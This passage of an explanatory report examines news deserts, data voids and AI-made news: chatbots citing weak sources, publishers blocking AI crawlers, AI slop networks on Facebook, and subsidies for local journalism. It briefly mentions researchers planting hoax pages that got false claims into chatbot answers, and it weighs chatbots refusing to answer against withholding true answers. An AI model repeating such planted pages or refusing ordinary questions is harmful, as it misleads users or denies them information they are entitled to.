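The chatbots could write and reason in Hindi, but they often failed to find the Hindi article. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered 10–12% because they found that figure in English-language sources. Such an answer counts as an error even though the source may be respectable. Chatbots did worse in Hindi partly because BBC Hindi published more local stories, which they handled badly in every language, but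 a smaller gap remained among stories on the same topic.

In this case reliable coverage existed, but the search failed to find it. For the user, the result can be similar to a data void. However, the wrong answers mostly came from ordinary English pages, and Suzgun and colleagues were not looking for disinformation. Their findings suggest that poor retrieval makes chatbots less accurate, but don't show that it makes them more likely to repeat deliberate falsehoods.

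Evidence about deliberate falsehoods in different languages is weaker. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages and found that they did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi attributes this to weaker fact-checking and more state-controlled news in those languages. Sadeghi also reports, without giving rates, that tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre found chatbots particularly likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

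In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, language made little difference to how often Russian state sources appeared in chatbots' answers. They appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These languages all have large news industries, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when reliable pages are scarce.

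Chatbots' safeguards also differ between languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Copilot moderated answers about the 2024 elections much better in English than in German or Dutch. Germany and the Netherlands have plenty of reliable news, so a chatbot can do worse in a language even when coverage is good. A convincing test of the effect of scarcity would compare well-covered and poorly covered subjects within each language, to keep the quality of the safeguards constant.

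### When reliable publishers block AI crawlers

Reliable pages can also be scarce for chatbots because publishers disallow AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the average reputable news site with a robots.txt file named 15.5 AI crawlers in it, compared with 0.77 for the average misinformation site. By May 2025, about 45% of reputable sites disallowed OpenAI's retrieval bot, ChatGPT-User. Fewer than 5% of misinformation sites disallowed any particular AI crawler.

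If chatbots obeyed these instructions, misinformation sites would make up a larger share of what they could read. The researchers' lists had roughly five reputable sites for every misinformation site. At that ratio, if 45 of 100 reputable sites and one of 20 misinformation sites blocked a chatbot, the share of misinformation sites would rise from 17% (20 of 120) to 26% (19 of 74). *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models how this could get worse over time. In the model, the best publishers block first because they have other ways to earn money, and the quality of the pages left for AI search declines.

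However, the gap between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller when sites refuse requests instead of relying on crawlers to obey a file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of two crawlers from the AI company Anthropic. About a quarter of each group refused ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites). More reputable sites (18.0%) than misinformation sites (10.2%) refused the other crawler, Anthropic-AI.

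Publishers that block AI crawlers may also reverse that decision. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of top publishers had started blocking the crawlers at some point since mid-2023, and that their total traffic then fell. Some unblocked the crawlers in 2024.

Steinacker-Olsztyn told Fast Company Middle East that AI models take in and repeat less reputable content as a result of the blocking. That is plausible, but the team did not test it. They looked at what websites allow and had no data on what companies used for training or what chatbots wrote.

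The little evidence about chatbots' answers is mixed. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that block at least one of its retrieval bots. The same marketing firm had found that 71% of top news sites block some retrieval bot, so blocking may have had little effect on how often ChatGPT cited a site. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of bots and perhaps different sites. Chatbots might still cite sites that block them because they ignore robots.txt, read copies on other sites or use pages under licence.

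Blocking does seem to work for some outlets. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that take its content without permission. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The researchers suggest that Grok's maker may be less strict about following such restrictions.

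Every question came from a BBC story, yet Claude answered 90.4% correctly and GPT-5 answered 85.0%. They could usually find the facts in other outlets' reports of the same events. Grok scored 95.0%, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute its lead to the BBC.

A news site's decision to block chatbots should matter more when no other outlet has the story. If a national broadcaster blocks a chatbot, the chatbot can still draw on dozens of other newsrooms that covered the same election. But suppose a false post claims that a town council sold the local reservoir. If the town's only newspaper blocks the chatbot, the chatbot may find nothing about the reservoir except the false post, even though the paper's website reports that the council never sold it.

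## Documented cases of AI-made news filling a gap

Journalists and researchers have found many operations that publish AI-made news, including some in places that lack real news. To judge such a case, a reader needs to know what news was missing, what appeared instead, who ran the operation and how many people it reached. It is harder to establish whether the lack of news explains an operation's reach, because similar operations also reach many people where news is plentiful.

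### Vietnamese Facebook pages, with and without a news ban

Meta blocks news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, but Canadian reporters still publish news about the country elsewhere. Lavigne and colleagues traced 340 pages, mostly to operators in Vietnam, that take advantage of that coverage. According to Lavigne in CTV News' *‘News slop’ accounts targeting Canadians on Facebook with misinformation* (2026), the pages use AI to write thousands of fake stories about trending topics. A reader who doubted one of these stories could often find real reporting on the same topic, but only by leaving Facebook.

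In September 2026, reporters at CBC and Radio-Canada found a similar business when they linked a Vietnamese company, HTV, to a network of Facebook pages and websites with misleading or false headlines (Szeto, Yates and colleagues, 2026, *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*). Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same headline, quotes their account of how HTV made money. It mass-produced articles with AI and posted them on Facebook with links to its own websites, where advertisements for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and Nova Scotia tourism surrounded the text. Canadian companies and public bodies paid for advertising in the 340-page network without realising it, because Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed the ads for them.

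The 340 pages have a median of 11,000 followers, and their posts since 2025 have averaged about 267 reactions, comments and shares. A few viral posts can account for most of a total, so the average is a poor guide to any one story. The operators rename pages in batches, so some followers may have signed up for something else. More importantly, the figures combine several countries, so they cannot show whether the ban helped the pages reach more Canadians.

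Similar pages thrive in countries where Facebook does not block news. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes an investigation by Belgian and Dutch fact-checkers, who linked many of the pages and sites they found to BeeUp, a Vietnamese company. The pages falsely announced the deaths of the Dutch king and the Belgian cyclist Eddy Merckx, among others. Lead Stories also monitors such pages aimed at Americans. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) covers a network that makes money from anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim posts. AFP's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) covers pages that began with sport and human-interest stories before some moved to politics.

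| Audience | Does Facebook block news there? | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, the US, the UK and Europe | Only in Canada | 340 pages, 355,296 posts since 2025 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | No | More than 750 pages, almost a million posts in two years |
| United States (Lead Stories) | No | At least 300 pages |
| United States (Cambodia-linked network) | No | More than 500 pages with 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites |
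| Australia | No | More than a dozen pages, some posts with thousands of shares |

Belgium and the Netherlands together have about 30 million people, fewer than Canada, yet the fact-checkers found more than twice as many pages there as in the whole 340-page network. This is strong evidence that these businesses do not need a news ban. It doesn't show that Belgians and Dutch people see more fake news than Canadians, because each count depends on how hard the investigators looked.

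The false death notices also show that a made-up story can spread even where reliable news is available. Belgian and Dutch broadcasters would report the death of a king or a cycling legend within minutes, so readers should have been able to tell from their silence that the story was false. Some of these stories went viral anyway. People may have reacted before checking or not cared much whether the story was true.

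Money and weaker moderation could explain much of the growth. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) found that Facebook itself was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for AI-made spam. They learned how to make it from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. Later that year Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported on hundreds of pages that had tens of millions of followers and were apparently run mostly from Vietnam. One page drew over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares with a false claim that the comedian Stephen Colbert and the broadcaster Rachel Maddow were planning a new show.

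Lead Stories had written about such networks by 2021, two years before Meta blocked news in Canada. They have since appeared in Sweden, Poland, Hungary and France. A cause common to all these countries, such as cheaper AI text or Meta's rules, fits this pattern better than a ban in one of them. The United States is an imperfect comparison, though, because Facebook users there were also seeing less news. Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality sources lost visibility too. Hoax pages may have grown in the United States partly because people's feeds contained less of everything else.

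The ban could still have increased the pages' reach in Canada. The network's operators reuse one story for different public figures, so researchers could test this by comparing versions of the same story in different countries. They would count the interactions each version drew on pages with the same number of followers. If Canadian versions did better across hundreds of such pairs, the ban would be a plausible cause. Canadians might also just like these stories more, so it would help to repeat the comparison after Meta restores news.

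Canadians also encounter AI-made political content on platforms that carry news. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took the faces of real influencers, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips to match scripts, often written by AI, about the trade war with the United States. From 7 August 2026 the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views, an average of about 6,900 each. The operators almost certainly work outside North America.

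Canadian news outlets can publish on TikTok but not on Instagram, so researchers could use this network to compare the two platforms within one country. They would look for deepfakes that appeared on both and compare their views with those of genuine political videos on each. If the deepfakes did relatively better on Instagram, missing news might be part of the reason. The total of 22.1 million views combines both platforms, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

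### Advertisements that looked like CBC and CTV

The advertisements that imitated CBC and CTV during Canada's 2025 election are a better case for studying belief, because researchers asked Canadians about them. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fraud worked. Facebook users saw what looked like a news report, sometimes a deepfake video of the Liberal leader, Mark Carney. It linked to a fake article that invited readers to leave contact details and invest about $350 on a fraudulent trading platform. Many ads attacked or praised party leaders, but the fraudsters seem to have used politics mainly to get attention.

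The fraudsters paid Facebook to show these ads, so the news ban can't explain how many people saw them. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) identified 83 pages behind the ads. Of the pages Meta had not removed, three quarters had fewer than ten followers. If the ban made a difference, it must have made the ads more convincing or harder to check.

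A scam of this kind needs very few believers. One page using the CBC/Radio-Canada logo spent about 1,000 Canadian dollars on five ads, which were shown around 10,000 times. Three victims paying $350 each would have covered the cost of the ads. Another page's ads drew up to 4,000 reactions, and the researchers used these to estimate that a single ad had about 100,000 views. A survey of average belief might find no change even while the scam was making a good profit.

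In a survey of 2,656 Canadians during the campaign, 24% said they had seen a post or web page imitating a real news source in the past month. Of those, 60% said they recognised it as fake immediately and 40% said they realised only later. About one in ten respondents (40% of 24%) had thus seen an imitation and not spotted it at first.

The survey probably makes people look better at spotting fakes than they are. Anyone who still believed a fake CBC article would not report having seen an imitation, and might have joined the 24% who were unsure. If a quarter of the unsure respondents had in fact seen a fake and missed it, the proportion who recognised one immediately would fall from 60% to 48%:

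14.4 ÷ (24 + 6) = 48%

The researchers also read 770 comments under the ads, about three quarters of which warned that the content was fake. But people who see through a scam have more reason to comment than people who are considering it, so the proportion of sceptics among all viewers was probably lower.

The ban could have made the ad either more or less believable. Canadians could not look up CBC's real posts on Facebook to compare them with the ad. Anyone who knew about the ban could have recognised the ad as fake, because a genuine CBC news report could not appear in a Canadian's feed, but most Canadian Facebook users did not know about the ban. Aengus Bridgman told The Express Tribune (2025) that users often don't realise that what they are consuming is not verified news.

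The fraudsters also used real journalism, copying parts of a genuine CBC article and a Calgary Herald column and turning a CBC video on TikTok into a deepfake. A cautious reader who searched for the quotations could find them in a real newspaper and conclude that the whole article was genuine. The scam depended on people trusting CBC, just as the impersonator in the earlier tax example depended on trust.

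Nobody has firmly established who ran the ads. None of the remaining pages listed a location in Canada. Nearly 40% listed no location at all, and the rest most often listed the United States, Ukraine or Vietnam. Advertisers supply these locations themselves, and Meta does not verify them. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the code of some fake CBC articles contained lines in Cyrillic, which one report took as a sign of possible Russian involvement. But Ukrainians and Bulgarians also write in Cyrillic, and anyone can buy or copy a website template.

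Some of the sites showed the fake CBC article only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses. When the researchers tried the same link through France, Mexico, Hong Kong and other places, they got a harmless article about a musical performance. They worried that the campaign might be singling out Canada. A simpler explanation is that CBC means little to people in France, so the fraudsters had no reason to show them the article. Hiding it from foreign visitors would also make the site harder to investigate. The fraudsters may have used other links for other countries. Facebook was not blocking news in Ireland, but the country's central bank warned in December 2024 that Quantum AI, a name that also appeared in the Canadian scam, was using deepfakes and fake newspaper articles to deceive people.

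### Local names without local reporters

Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in 2024 that the Ashland Daily Tidings, a newspaper founded in Ashland, Oregon, in 1876, had closed in 2023 and that a website using its name appeared soon afterwards. The site listed eight reporters and published AI-written articles. Some bylines were the names of real journalists elsewhere, including a British travel writer who had nothing to do with the site. The broadcaster described the operators as scammers but could not identify them.

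The closure clearly made this fraud possible, because nobody could have taken over the name so easily while the paper was publishing. It is less clear that a shortage of news made the fraud succeed. Ashland still had a local news site, started by a former editor of the paper, so residents could get news elsewhere. The operators gained a familiar name that readers already trusted and search engines already ranked highly. Nobody published figures for how many residents read or believed the articles, and operators seeking advertising money could have profited from readers anywhere.

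An operator that can't use an old newspaper's name can invent local reporters. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) describes a news website with three AI journalists, one of them presented as an Inuk reporter covering Nunavut, the northern Canadian territory where most people are Inuit. Such a byline relies on trust in a community rather than an institution, because readers may assume that an Inuk reporter lives among the people in the story and would have to answer to them for errors.

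People can also use AI to produce local news without intending to deceive anyone. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes Prism News, a network of sites that uses AI to rewrite local reporting in northern Michigan. Critics worry about its accuracy and its effect on trust. Any errors in its articles would be disinformation only if somebody intended to mislead readers.

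Prism News is also a poor substitute for a missing newspaper, because it needs other people's reporting to rewrite. If no reporter attends a council meeting, the software has no article to work from. Prism News may weaken the outlets it depends on if readers stop visiting them. An AI rewriting service can make a county look better supplied with news while the number of reporters there stays the same or falls.

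### Imitation local sites in election campaigns

Political groups were building imitation local news sites before ChatGPT existed. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. The sites mixed stories about local sport and attractions with articles promoting Democratic candidates and attacking Republicans.

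Similar sites appeared before the 2026 elections. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six sites run by the group One Nation in states with important Senate races, including Iowa Voice and Ohio Pulse. The Alaska Navigator's web address was registered on 20 March 2026, but its operators used FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content, to add an article dated January, which made the site look more established. In California, The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) examined the California Courier, whose Facebook page declared, "Our mission is transparency," but whose website did not name its owners.

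The operators seem to have chosen places for their political value. Axios found the 2022 network in ten swing states, and One Nation picked states with close Senate races. The operators would probably have chosen the same states whether or not the towns there had newspapers, so the networks' locations are no evidence that they look for news deserts. Missing local news might still affect which towns within a state the sites write about, or how many residents take them for real papers.

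The browsing study of American news deserts found that readers rarely visited such sites in 2021. Operators therefore had to find readers elsewhere. One way is through paid posts on Facebook, and Popular Information traced One Nation's sites through the advertising disclosures there. Chatbots may now be another way. NPR reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT had cited sites posing as local news outlets in that year's House races, while Google's products did not promote them.

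Google's products did not promote the sites, although they draw on the same web as ChatGPT. This suggests that a shortage of reliable pages about a House candidate was not enough by itself to put a fake local paper into an answer. ChatGPT and Google may have searched with different words, ranked pages differently or excluded particular sites. Missing coverage can make an imitation site more likely to appear, but a company's choices also affect whether users see it. NPR's finding does not show how many voters read the answers or changed their minds.

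### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Most documented cases cover an operation only after it began using AI. Wack and colleagues (2025), in PNAS Nexus, compared DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website that posed as a Washington news outlet, before and after it adopted AI. Its operators had been copying articles from other outlets, and in September 2023 they started using a language model to rewrite them.

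After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore let the operators publish more without making the articles less persuasive. The experiment is better evidence about belief than Facebook page counts and interaction totals, because the researchers asked readers directly.

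The effect on the public depends on whether more articles reach more people. Suppose a site publishes 10 articles a day and each persuades 5 of its 100 readers. If AI doubles the output and every new article finds another 100 readers, the site persuades 100 people a day instead of 50. If the same 1,000 readers are spread over 20 articles, it still persuades 50. Covering a wider range of subjects makes the site more likely to gain readers, since different stories can attract different people.

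Comparing the periods before and after the change is also weaker evidence than random assignment, because the operators may have hired new staff or received new instructions in the same months, and the news itself changed. The experiment did not compare people who had a trusted source with people who had lost one. Washington has many reporters, so the site was hardly filling a local gap. Its operators invented a source that looked local to give their stories more authority.

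### Which operations get caught

These cases show in some detail how people use AI to imitate or replace news outlets, but they cannot show how common this is, because investigators find some operations much more easily than others. The figures below are invented.

| Fake news sites | Number that exist | Chance of discovery | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with 100 readers each | 950 | 1% | about 10 |
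| Large, with 100,000 readers each | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Large sites make up 5% of all the sites in this example but about three quarters of those that investigators find. Anyone who judged by known cases would greatly overestimate how many people a typical fake site reaches. Clumsy operators are also easier to catch, because investigators often start from reused pictures, shared code or identical stories on many pages. An operator who avoided all three might go unnoticed for years.

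A lack of local news probably also hides some cases, so the places with the least coverage could have the fewest known cases. Public broadcasters exposed the Belgian and Dutch networks, the fake Ashland paper and the Vietnamese company that targeted Canadians. Meta removed 13 of the Australian pages only after AFP asked about them. A county without reporters may have nobody who knows that the council meeting in an AI-written article never took place, or who has time to find out who produced the article.

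To estimate how often fake outlets fill gaps, researchers would have to start with places rather than known fakes. They could draw a random sample of several hundred towns, some with a newspaper and some without, and use the same method to search for fake sites, pages and groups that claim to serve each town. They could then ask residents which of these they had seen and whether they believed particular stories. Towns where the researchers found no fakes, which journalists have no reason to write about, would count as much as the rest.

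## Do defences that add reliable information work?

An accurate report weakens a falsehood only if someone writes the report, people come across it and they believe it. Subsidies are meant to get more reports written, while free subscriptions, payment laws and changes to search engines and chatbots are meant to help people come across them. Most evaluations measure only the step that the defence is meant to fix, so a defence can be judged a success without making anyone harder to deceive.

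### Paying for local reporting

Most subsidies for local news pay part of a reporter's wages. Pearce (2026), in *Local News is Disappearing. Here’s How State Lawmakers Can Help in 2027*, counts six American states that directed more than $80 million to local news in 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Community NEWS Act on 30 September. According to *California’s Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), an explainer by Rebuild Local News, the campaign group that sponsored the law, an outlet gets a yearly tax credit of $20,000 for each of its first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that, plus another $15,000 for every new post. If the credit exceeds the outlet's tax bill, the state pays the difference in cash.

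The group expects the law to provide more than $200 million over five years, with the first money arriving in 2028. The state will pay for it by ending companies' tax deductions for executive pay above $1 million. Analysts for the California State Assembly estimated that an earlier version would cost $22 million in its first budget year and about $50 million in each of the next two. The California Department of Finance opposed the bill in its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026).

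To qualify for the credit, an outlet must name its owners, publish a corrections policy and carry liability insurance, and no political action committee may control it. These rules exclude imitation local news sites that hide their backers. An AI content farm without staff also gets nothing, because the credit depends on employing people. But officials do not judge the quality of an outlet's journalism. An outlet can receive $35,000 in the first year of a new post, which is also the lowest full-time salary that qualifies, so a careless publisher who is open about ownership could hire someone at almost no cost. Rebuild Local News defends the rules by arguing that they keep the government out of editorial decisions.

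Illinois has had a similar credit since 2024. It pays out more than $4 million a year and supports hundreds of jobs at over 130 outlets, yet 30 newspapers closed in the state between July 2025 and August 2026. More might have closed without the credit, but we cannot tell from these totals.

New Jersey instead gives grants through its Civic Information Consortium, which has awarded $12.9 million in 212 grants since 2021, according to *Impact Report 2025-2026* (Siemazsko, 2026). Between the end of May 2025 and April 2026, 33 of the organisations it funds published 9,576 original local stories, and the 30 with traffic data drew 15.1 million website visits. The Consortium's campaign page, *Take Action*, lists greater vulnerability to misinformation among the results of losing local news, but these counts do not test that claim.

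Politicians can also cut such grants quickly. The governor's draft budget for 2027 included no money for the Consortium. Legislators restored $1 million, down from $2.5 million the year before, according to Free Press' *New Jersey Lawmakers Restore Funding for the Civic Information Consortium* (2026).

Canada's Local Journalism Initiative pays for reporters in underserved communities and lets other outlets republish their work for free. It spent C$36.1 million in its first three years. *Evaluation of the Local Journalism Initiative, 2019-20 to 2021-22* (2024), by Canadian Heritage, the government department that funds the scheme, found that it improved access to local news mostly in places that already had a little. It did worse in news deserts, where there may be no news organisation to apply for the money. The evaluators also lacked the data to show that producing more articles led people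 to read more news.

Reporters who depend on government money may hesitate to criticise the government. In New Canadian Media's *A new study examines the consequences of taxpayer-funded journalism*, Canadian Heritage replied that independent bodies administer the funding and that the department does not direct or review coverage. This keeps officials out of individual stories, but they still decide whether to renew the scheme. For example, according to Canadian Heritage's *Local Journalism Initiative 2025-2027*, the largest current agreement commits 12.55 million dollars to the Canadian News Media Association and ends in March 2027.

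A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government had provided up to £12 million for local media, according to Hansard. A peer had asked for more money for the BBC scheme that pays for council reporters. The peer also wanted small publishers to have priority because large regional companies hold more than 80% of the contracts, but the minister promised neither.

The main results of the American and Canadian schemes concern jobs, stories and readers, not misinformation. The British study of local social media groups comes closest to showing whether subsidies reduce misinformation, but it compared places with and without local media, not with and without a subsidy. Canadian Heritage's evaluators surveyed both funded and unfunded news organisations, but they would have learned more about deception by asking residents near both kinds whether they believed the same false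 claims.

### Free subscriptions that few people used

More reporting cannot help people who do not read it. Hopkins and Gorton (2024), in *Unsubscribed and undemanding*, offered 2,529 Pennsylvanians free online subscriptions to leading newspapers in their state, and only 44 (1.7%) accepted. The researchers made the offer in 2021 by postcard and targeted social media messages, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *They gave local news away for free. Virtually nobody wanted it* (2024). Two people who responded did not trust the local papers on offer. One returned the invitation with a note calling the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette awful and the people who ran it bigoted, and the other commented, "no thanks! Fake News".

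Hopkins and Gorton found little sign that offering newspaper subscriptions changed people's knowledge or attitudes, but so few people accepted that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of reading the newspapers. Even if all 44 subscribers had stopped believing some false claim, belief across the 2,529 people offered a subscription would have fallen by only 1.7 percentage points. An experiment with 5,059 participants can reliably detect only changes of about 3 to 4 points or more. The result is therefore strong evidence about the effect of offering subscriptions, but almost no evidence about the effect of reading the newspapers. They also promoted state and local news in people's Facebook feeds. More people took this up, but the effects were similarly limited.

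University at Buffalo's *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (2026) describes a similar experiment that the political scientist Andrew Trexler ran in North Carolina. About half of the participants received two months of free access to Raleigh's News & Observer around the 2022 midterm elections. Only 19 people (3.8% of that group) logged in, and five of them used the subscription ten times or more.

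The newspaper also emailed the group dozens of newsletters. About a quarter of the group unsubscribed, but tracking data suggested that recipients opened more than half of the emails, so low take-up explains the result less well here. The group was still no more knowledgeable about politics and no more trusting of the media than the comparison group. But it had only about 500 members, so Trexler could have missed a modest effect.

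### When people do start to read

Censorship is a more extreme case of missing news. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen majority of them 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half of the students who received only the tools never used them. Fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*.

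For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites. They sent newsletters introducing the sites, then news quizzes with small cash rewards. Time on the New York Times' Chinese website rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the rewards stopped. About 23% of those who had newly discovered foreign news later paid to keep their access. Students also came to trust foreign outlets more after reading them. Chen and Yang conclude that students had avoided foreign news mainly because they underestimated its value, not because they feared the government.

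Reading foreign news also changed what students knew and believed. Those who had started to read it were 42.4% more likely to know about censored events, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and reported 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government. Their knowledge also spread a little to their roommates, who were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question correctly if it was about an event the student knew of.

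The experiment shows that restoring a missing source can change beliefs, but only after someone persuades people to use it. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The experiment does not measure protection against fabricated stories. Censorship mostly hides real events, so the students learned things they had not known. Rejecting an invented story instead requires either a report that contradicts it or enough confidence in the outlet to notice that it has not reported the story.

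A French experiment got a much better response to free newspapers. Briole, Cage and Prat (2026, *Making Teenagers Read Newspapers*) randomly assigned 243 high schools to four groups in the 2024–25 school year. One group gave students a year's subscription to the national newspaper Le Monde, one taught lessons about the media, one did both, and one did neither. Dudley (2026, *Project gets high schoolers reading newspapers*) reports that 70% of the 2,494 students who received only the subscription activated it, and nearly two thirds of those visited the site at least 50 times.

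Students in deprived schools gained 0.20 to 0.31 standard deviations in news knowledge, closing 45 to 70% of their earlier gap with other students. Nearly a year later, the paid subscription rate was 8 percentage points higher. The lessons did not substitute for the newspaper. Andrea Prat told Dudley that media literacy programmes make people "more skeptical in general" and so do not encourage them to engage with news.

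Free access alone therefore worked in France but not in Pennsylvania or North Carolina. The French students were younger and received the offer through their school. Le Monde is also a prestigious national paper, while many Americans regard their local papers as poor or irrelevant. *Access to Information, News Consumption and Democratic Participation*, a new experiment that runs until June 2028, may show which barrier matters most. One group of young French adults gets free access to a national newspaper for nine months, and another gets recommendations for news that is already free. If the recommendations work as well as the subscription, the problem is attention more than price.

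The French school experiment also comes closer than the American ones to measuring whether people are deceived. *Access to Information, News Consumption and Democratic Participation* (Briole, Cagé and Prat, 2025), the trial's registration, lists the ability to detect misinformation among the main outcomes. Briole, Cagé and Prat report gains of 0.08 to 0.26 standard deviations in media literacy skills. This measure is broader than the ability to detect misinformation, and it does not establish how students would react to a convincing AI-written article about their own town.

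### Laws that make platforms pay

People can come across news in a social media feed without looking for it. This avoids some of the problems with free subscriptions and is a good reason to want news back on platforms that have dropped it. Payment laws also aim to provide money by making platforms pay for the news they carry.

Canada's Online News Act got news outlets money from Google, but it also led Meta to block news on Facebook. The Canadian Journalism Collective distributes Google's payments, according to the Cultural Policy Hub. The money may help a small-town paper stay open, but its stories cannot reach Canadians on Facebook while Meta's block lasts.

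A platform might block news if a law makes carrying it unprofitable. Suppose news posts earn a platform $20 million a year, but the law would make it pay $60 million a year to carry them. The platform would lose $40 million a year by carrying news and could avoid that loss by blocking it. A stricter law with higher payments would give it more reason to do so.

In December 2024 the Australian government proposed the News Bargaining Incentive as a way round this. Large platforms would owe a charge whether or not they carried news, but could reduce it by signing deals with publishers. If the charge were $60 million and signing deals brought a platform's total cost down to $50 million, the platform would save $10 million by signing.

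| Platform's choice (invented figures) | Law that applies only if it carries news | Charge it owes either way |
|---|---|---|
| Pays publishers and carries news | loses $40 million | loses $30 million |
| Pays publishers but blocks news | has no reason to do this | loses $50 million |
| Pays no publishers and blocks news | loses nothing | loses $60 million |

The Australian design protects publishers' income better than people's access to news. Blocking news no longer saves the platform money, but the platform's only reason to carry news is the $20 million that the posts earn. If Meta is right that people use Facebook just as much without news, the true figure is close to zero, and the company could pay the publishers and still leave their posts out.

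Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recommends requiring large platforms to make high-quality information more prominent during elections and crises. This would not create a new payment for platforms to avoid, but somebody would have to decide which information was good enough, and a government could misuse that power. Full Fact wants clear criteria and published thresholds to limit this risk. The requirement would achieve little on Canadian Facebook today, because the platform has hardly any news posts to promote.

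The evidence that payment laws reduce deception is very weak. No one has tested whether Google's payments to publishers have this effect, and the Canadian figures from 2023 conflict on whether unreliable sources gained from Facebook's news block. The evidence is much clearer that Canadians saw less news on Facebook, so a payment law can worsen the loss of trusted news.

### Filling data voids

A cheaper defence is to publish an accurate page about a subject before many people search for it. If the only pages about the town's reservoir are hoaxes, even a short page explaining who owns it would give search engines and chatbots an accurate source. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids in advance.

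A council, a newspaper or a fact-checking group could write the page, but readers have to trust whoever does. People who suspect the council of selling the reservoir may not accept its denial. In a UK poll for Full Fact in March 2026, more people distrusted than trusted every institution in the survey as a source of accurate information, except government department websites. That is encouraging for official pages about vaccines or voting, but it doesn't show that people trust their local council.

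The page also has to appear early. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, some outlets corrected the false story only once searches had died down. If 80% of searches happen in the first six hours (an invented figure), a page published the next day can reach at most a fifth of them. Writers can prepare pages for elections and wildfires, but they can't predict which town will have the next shooting.

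Even an early correction fails if people do not find it. Aslett and colleagues found that searching still raised belief in false articles months after publication, long enough for corrections to appear. Some corrections may have used different words from the false articles, as happened with "engineered famine". An accurate page therefore needs to include the phrases people type into search engines.

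Using those phrases risks publicising the falsehood, as CNN's interview with David Hogg did for "crisis actors". Suppose 20% of the people who have heard a false claim believe it, and a newspaper's correction would reduce that to 10%. The correction would also introduce the claim to 10,000 readers who had not heard it, and 1% of them (100 people) would believe it. If 1,000 people had already heard the claim, 100 of them would stop believing it, so the total number of believers would stay the same. If 5,000 had heard it, 500 would stop believing it, and there would be 400 fewer believers overall.

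Publishing a page is less risky than promoting it, because an unadvertised page mainly reaches people who are already searching. A newspaper could put a plain account of the reservoir's ownership on its website, and address a claim on its front page only if it has spread widely. However, it is hard to measure how far a claim has spread in private groups.

The evidence for filling voids with accurate pages is promising but indirect. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, chatbots never cited the Pravda network when asked about widely debunked claims. Guerra and colleagues' hoaxes showed that one page can be enough to get a claim into a chatbot's answers, so one accurate page might be enough too. But neither team added accurate pages about some claims and not others, so neither showed whether filling a void reduces false answers, let alone false beliefs.

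### What chatbots could do with weak evidence

AI companies can act before anyone fills a void by changing how their chatbots treat the pages they find. For example, they could prefer sites that independent raters consider reliable. A chatbot that used only such sites would probably have ignored Guerra and colleagues' hoaxes, but it might also ignore a new, unrated local news site that could be the only one in its town. The rule is safest for subjects with many good sources, but it is also least useful there.

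A chatbot can also decline to answer. Suppose it finds one page of unknown reliability for each of 100 questions, and 70 of those pages are accurate. If it refuses to use them, it avoids 30 false answers but withholds 70 true ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about medicines or voting, but not for questions about a village fete.

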